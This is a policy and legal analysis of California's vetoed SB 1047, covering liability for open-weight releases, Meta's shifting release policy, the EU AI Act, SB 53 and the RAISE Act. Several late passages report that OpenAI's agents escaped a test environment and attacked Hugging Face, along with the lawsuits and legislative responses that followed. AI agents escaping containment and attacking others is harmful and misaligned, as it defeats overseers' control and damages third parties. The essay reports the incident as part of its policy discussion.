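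The rest of the licence would have remained in force. If a startup built a product on an open model and lost customers because the model gave bad answers, the disclaimer would still have protected the developer, since bad answers would not by themselves have violated the act. The developer could also have kept its rules against criminal use.

Even without the clause, a disclaimer would have given little protection after a catastrophe. It binds only people who accept the licence, which neither the Attorney General nor the residents of a city that lost power would have done. California's Civil Code already voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own violations of law, whether wilful or negligent.

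The clause would have stopped developers from using indemnities to pass on their liability under the act. This would have mattered when a bank or cloud company adopted an open model, since it might have had the money to honour an indemnity. But developers would have lost almost nothing in the cases that worried critics most, because they could not have collected much from an anonymous person who downloaded the weights to attack a power grid.

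A company might instead have tried to publish weights through a subsidiary with few assets. Section 22606(c)(2) would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. The company could still have bought insurance, because an insurer does not accept liability in exchange for access to a model, but California does not allow insurers to cover punitive damages.

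### How much of the liability already existed

Wiener and Mowshowitz argued that a careless developer already faced ruinous lawsuits under the general duty of care. Mowshowitz predicted that after a catastrophe such a company would "probably" lose under existing law and might owe massive punitive damages. He thought the main differences under the bill, after something went wrong, would be that a court could consider the developer's safety protocol and that the Attorney General would have clear standing to sue.

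Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was much narrower. Most people use software under a contract with its developer, and California's economic loss rule generally prevents them from suing for negligence over purely financial losses that the contract governs. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which the state Supreme Court rejected a homeowner's claim that his bank had negligently handled his requests to change his mortgage.

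That is a good answer when a customer's software fails, but it does not cover most of the harms SB 1047 addressed. The rule does not protect a careless company from claims for death, injury or damaged property, and most victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with the developer.

The firm's argument is stronger for purely economic losses, which it did not discuss. In 2015 a gas storage facility near Los Angeles began leaking, and thousands of people left the area. Local businesses sued the gas company for the trade they lost. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover these losses in negligence, even though they had no contract with the company.

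A cyberattack on the power grid could have similar results. Suppose that $100 million of the $500 million loss was damage to equipment and the rest was lost trade at businesses that suffered no physical damage. Under existing negligence law, those businesses would probably recover nothing, leaving the developer liable for about $100 million. SB 1047 counted "damage" without excluding lost trade, and let the Attorney General recover "monetary damages". If a court had read both phrases broadly, the act would have created $400 million of new liability. A court might instead have applied the existing negligence rule, because the act did not clearly replace it.

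The act would also have made lawsuits under existing law easier to win. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. Victims could not have sued under SB 1047 itself, but they could have tried to use a violation to raise this presumption. They could also have quoted the published protocol and the yearly audit report, which would have had to list any failures to comply. Mowshowitz expected much of the act's effect to come from such ordinary lawsuits.

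A good protocol would have helped an open developer in court, but a plaintiff could have used a weak one as evidence against the developer. If the developer predicted in its protocol that others could cheaply retrain the model, but proposed only refusal training as a safeguard, the plaintiff could have used the protocol to show that the developer knew the safeguard would fail.

The difference was greater before anyone was hurt. Negligence law allows no claim for damages until there is an injury. Under SB 1047, failing to write a protocol or hire an auditor would itself have been a violation, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance. Following the act would not have protected a developer from other claims, because section 22608 made its duties "cumulative" with those under existing law. So Wiener and Mowshowitz were largely right about liability for deaths, injuries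 and damaged property, but the act would have added duties, evidence and perhaps a new kind of recoverable loss.

### Suing without SB 1047

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents, which had escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* did not need SB 1047, because it relies on existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

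The lawsuit weakens the claim that SB 1047 would have introduced a public enforcer, although no court has yet decided whether Bonta's theories are sound. Those theories may also apply less well to open weights, because the complaint concerns OpenAI's own testing and its public assurances that the testing was safe, not what others did with a published model.

An older case suggests that the nuisance theory might extend to products their makers no longer control. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for home interiors decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous. A developer who published weights after finding a serious danger might face a similar claim.

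Penalties under existing law are smaller than those in SB 1047. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a court would have to find at least 6,000 violations to reach the $15 million that SB 1047 would have allowed for one. Information is also harder to get under existing law. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. SB 1047 would have given him the unredacted protocol and audit report on request.

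### How a cautious lawyer would weigh the risk

Suppose a company asks its lawyer whether to publish a covered model, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the weights contribute to a catastrophe. If they did, the company would have a 50% chance of losing in court under existing law and a 70% chance under SB 1047, because of the new evidence and the Attorney General's role. These figures are hypothetical.

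| Damages if the company loses | Expected cost under existing law | Expected cost under SB 1047 | Added by the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $250,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $14 million | $4 million |

The maximum first penalty of $15 million adds only $10,500 to the expected cost, and routine compliance might cost more. Mowshowitz cited a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. If the company expected publishing to bring in $50 million in goodwill and free improvements, none of these sums would change its decision.

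But lawyers consider more than the average cost. A $20 billion judgment would equal about a third of Meta's 2024 profit and would bankrupt most startups. The lawyer also cannot measure the one-in-1,000 chance, and if it is really one in 50, the expected cost under the act rises to $280 million. Published weights may also still be in use ten years later, which leaves more time for opinion to shift as Ng feared.

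Most of that exposure would exist without SB 1047, so a consistent lawyer would already be cautious. The act could still have changed the lawyer's advice, because it would have required a senior officer to sign an assessment of the catastrophes the model might cause, making a remote risk hard to ignore. The company could also easily have sold access instead. Even a modest increase in legal risk might then have been enough to stop publication if the company had little to gain from it, however much others would have benefited.

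## Evidence on whether legal duties stop companies from releasing weights

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can observe whether it would have stopped companies from releasing weights. The closest evidence is how companies have made that decision in the bill's absence and under other laws.

Companies have withheld weights for reasons other than the bill, but those decisions don't show how many more models it would have kept closed. The European Union's AI Act offers evidence on whether developers keep publishing weights under binding safety duties and large fines. But the European Commission has been able to impose those fines only since August 2026, and the Act has no equivalent of SB 1047's lawsuits for damages. California's SB 53 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act mostly require disclosure, so they provide little evidence of how companies would respond to a rule against unreasonably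 risky releases. New York's legislature passed such a rule in June 2025, but the state rewrote the law before the rule applied to any release.

### Meta's policy from Llama to Muse

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a commercial reason. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it did not lose sales by giving a model away, as a company that sells access would. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* contrasts that argument with his position a year later, after Meta had begun to feel it was falling behind its rivals.

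In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a set of rules for deciding which models to develop and release. Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause one of the catastrophes on its list, unless it could first reduce the risk. This promise resembles SB 1047's release clause, but Meta alone judged whether it had complied, and it faced no statutory penalty for a mistake.

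Zuckerberg announced a more cautious policy on 30 July 2025, writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). His other reasons, given on an earnings call the same day, were that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run and that publishing them might mainly help Meta's competitors.

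Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta announced it on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from the Llama family, which had received a middling reaction from users, and reports that Zuckerberg promised new open models later. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports that Meta offered selected partners a private preview through an API.

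A safety report dated 28 April suggests one obstacle to publishing the weights. In it, Meta (2026) concluded that its "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. Safeguards that depend on Meta running the model would not work on a downloaded copy, so this conclusion did not cover an open release. Meta did not say this was why it kept the model closed.

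Meta returned to open weights four months later, on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would resume open releases now that its new laboratory was "up and running", and that restricting open-source AI would be a mistake. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also published a long essay and complained that American restrictions benefited foreign laboratories.

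On 15 October Meta released a much larger model, with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, so SB 1047 probably would not have covered it.

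Meta gave the open version extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and found that this version met the release thresholds in its framework. Such training is easy to remove, so what the model can do without it matters more. Meta published the weights before its full evaluation report.

Meta released Muse Spark Open in October and introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, the same week. A Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* (2026), reports that Meta kept its most advanced technology closed. In early September, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

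### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

OpenAI moved towards openness while Meta was moving away from it. *American AI Companies Open Up To Counter China* (Yang) reports that the two gpt-oss models OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the release that July for more safety tests, though no law required him to, saying that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private.

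By late 2026 both companies were therefore publishing the weights of capable models but not of their best ones. Chinese developers have been more willing to publish their leading models. One likely reason is that a company with few foreign customers can win users by letting them run its model on their own machines, without sending data to China.

The Chinese releases also pressured American companies to release weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes the surging popularity of Chinese open models and a debate within the Trump administration about how to respond. This pressure would have existed under SB 1047 too, so a company that withheld its weights for fear of liability would have lost users to foreign competitors.

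### What Meta's change does to the predictions

In 2024, Lee thought SB 1047 might produce a strong proprietary tier of models and a much weaker open one. Open models now trail proprietary ones even without the bill, but only by a few months. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 and Meta had then released Muse Spark as a closed model, critics of the bill would probably have cited the release as proof that they were right. But the law would not have been the cause if Meta would have made the same decision without it.

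Meta's change also reduces the number of releases the bill could have prevented, because the bill would not have been responsible for models a company would have withheld anyway. LeCun and Lofgren seem to have assumed that, without the bill, companies such as Meta would keep publishing their strongest models, but by April 2026 Meta no longer did.

The bill could still have had an effect. A company already doubtful about publishing weights may need only a small additional reason to decide against it. Meta's return to open weights in August 2026 shows that its policy could change in either direction within months. If Meta had been close to undecided about Muse Spark Open and the bill had covered the model, a senior officer's duty to sign a risk assessment might have been enough to keep it closed.

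Meta also faced some legal pressure when it became more cautious. Zuckerberg's statement of July 2025 came seven weeks after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a rule against risky releases, and three days before the first European duties took effect. He mentioned neither, but companies seldom say publicly that they fear being sued, so his silence is only weak evidence that the law played no part.

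His stated reasons help to distinguish two kinds of withheld model. If Meta withholds a model because its weights would be dangerous, it is doing much the same as SB 1047's release clause would have required. The bill is irrelevant if Meta withholds a harmless model because competitors would benefit. Critics worried most about a third kind, harmless models that companies would have released if not for the legal risk, and Meta has not publicly identified any.

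### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act is the closest existing test of whether open developers can operate under binding safety duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and it sets no minimum training cost. Developers of such models must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

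The EU AI Act exempts open models from some of its documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risk, as Constantin explains. In practice, the strongest models therefore generally don't qualify. SB 1047 would have expressly prohibited developers from publishing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Act contains no such express prohibition, but the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and a developer can hardly satisfy a duty to mitigate risks if publishing the weights would undo its main safeguard.

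The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion is $4.9 billion. That is about 330 times SB 1047's maximum penalty, excluding damages, for a first violation involving a model that cost $150 million to train.

Developers can use the Commission's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter promise not to put a model on the market unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is close to SB 1047's release clause. OpenAI signed the code in summer 2025 and published the weights of gpt-oss within days of the duties taking effect, but the larger gpt-oss model used only about half of the threshold amount of computing power. Mistral, a French developer, also signed and still published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

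Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but the Act still applied to Meta. Muse Spark Open would have crossed the European threshold if Meta trained it on more than about 40 trillion tokens, roughly as many as it used for one of the Llama 4 models. Meta published it ten weeks after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and its announcement listed no excluded countries. So Meta seems to have been willing to publish a model at or near the European threshold despite a possible multibillion-dollar fine.

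Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more likely to have crossed the threshold. With 104 billion active weights, it needed about 16 trillion training tokens to do so, barely more than Moonshot used for the much smaller Kimi K2. Moonshot still published K3 in July 2026. This is weaker evidence of how a Californian company would behave, because European regulators, like California's Attorney General, would struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese company.

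Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz had relied on Meta's refusal in July 2024 to release its multimodal models in the EU. That dispute was mainly about privacy law, in particular whether Meta could train its models on Europeans' data. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another year. Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, also excluded individuals and companies based in the EU.

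The episode is still evidence that legal uncertainty can make Meta withhold weights, but the company withheld them from only one region. Meta could not have escaped SB 1047 by excluding Californian users from a licence, because its headquarters are in California. A developer with no presence in the state could more easily have avoided the law this way.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had predicted that SB 1047 would devastate the open-source community. Senator Scott Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, that June in a form much closer to SB 1047.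 Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047, enrolled text | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
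| Money threshold | $100 million of training compute | $100 million of training compute | $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to have safeguards | Reasonable care | "Appropriate" safeguards | Whatever the developer's own plan promises | Whatever the developer's own plan promises |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
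| Shutdown capability | Yes, for the developer's own copies | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The June version of RAISE kept the duty that mattered most to open developers, which barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some smaller models made by "distillation", or training one model on another's outputs, if the computing power cost more than $5 million. In that respect RAISE was broader than SB 1047.

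However, New York's legislators gave developers more protection when a third party misused a model. Under the June text, the harm counted against the developer only if its conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it through better design, security or safety procedures. A developer that released its weights could have argued that no available design would have stopped the attacker. A prosecutor would have answered that the developer could have kept the weights private, so the clause would not have settled the central dispute about SB 1047.

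SB 53 dropped SB 1047's rule against risky releases, duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement, mandatory audits and duty to make a model's actions traceable. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled. California Assembly staff stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", unlike the duty in SB 1047. Brookings describes the law as choosing transparency over control or restrictions on capabilities. Before the signing, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that legislators had already removed SB 1047's most controversial provision. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions.

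The law covers open models because it treats a developer as deploying a model when the developer makes it available for others to modify or copy. The developer's safety plan must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights, which implies that it may release others. The plan must also address how the developer decides whether its safeguards are good enough for deployment, but the law lets the developer set that standard.

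SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one way. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 excludes risks from publicly available information only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that instructions were already public because an open model the bill didn't cover gave the same ones. A developer can't make that argument under SB 53, but the consequences are slight because the law requires developers to assess and disclose the risk, not to withhold the model.

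Open-source advocates did not fight SB 53 as they had fought SB 1047. Meta called it a positive step. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, praised some provisions but objected that the state was regulating how companies develop AI, which he said could squeeze out startups. His colleague Anjney Midha attacked the June version of RAISE, saying it would hurt the United States in its race with its adversaries. Both objected to state regulation in general rather than to duties that an open developer cannot perform. Hugging Face does not appear to have campaigned against either law.

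The muted response suggests that publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents were never the main problem for open developers, but it does not show that they would have accepted SB 1047's other duties. Meta released two open models in 2026 while SB 53 was in force, but these releases are weak evidence of even that law's effect, because Muse Glimmer was far below its threshold of 10^26 operations and Muse Spark Open was probably below it.

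### What the parties said in 2026

Many of SB 1047's opponents signed Microsoft's joint statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, as well as OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed. More than 270 organisations had signed by the time Microsoft stopped adding names. Anthropic, which Axios calls the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier, did not sign. Axios also notes that a chipmaker like Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

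The signatories conceded much of the technical argument, writing that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Critics had used the same facts in 2024 to argue that open developers could not comply with SB 1047. In 2026 the signatories instead used them to introduce the argument that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as their attackers'. They opposed prohibiting open weights and asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

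That last phrase conflicts most clearly with SB 1047, which would have required developers to act before any harm occurred, but the letter does not mention the bill. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to discourage the federal government from banning or limiting open models. The letter is good evidence of which policies these companies want, but much weaker evidence of what they would do under a duty of reasonable care, since Meta published a large model under European duties it had publicly criticised.

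Derek Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that legal obligations should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control", and that lawmakers should not broadly require developers to monitor what other people do. He does not think open projects should be exempt from regulation. His main example is a California law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages at setup. That suits Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts. Legislators revised the law to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

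Some of SB 1047 fits Slater's principle, which ties duties to knowledge and control. Several duties applied only to the developer's own copies. The duty to test a model before release also fits, because at that point the developer has full control of the weights and can find out what a modified copy would do. The safeguards clause fits less well, since it covered other people's derivatives. But it too would have fit if a court had judged the developer by what it could have foreseen at release, as negligence law normally does.

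By then, California's politicians were mostly arguing about other issues. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a state official told legislators that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener, who believed SB 1047 would have covered it, told Mission Local that September, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Bores also called the veto a mistake, while Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

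*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). The attack strengthened the case for monitoring and incident reports, and it supports Wiener's general warning about risk. But it involved closed models under OpenAI's control, so it doesn't show whether his bill would have stopped open releases.

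Wiener did mention open models in the interview, when explaining why he had not called for a complete pause in AI development. He said that "countless" open-source models, many of them from overseas, were already available for anyone to download and manipulate, and that nobody fully understood their risks. He had reassured developers in 2024 that the bill covered no existing open model, but two years later he treated the spread of open models as something a pause could no longer undo.
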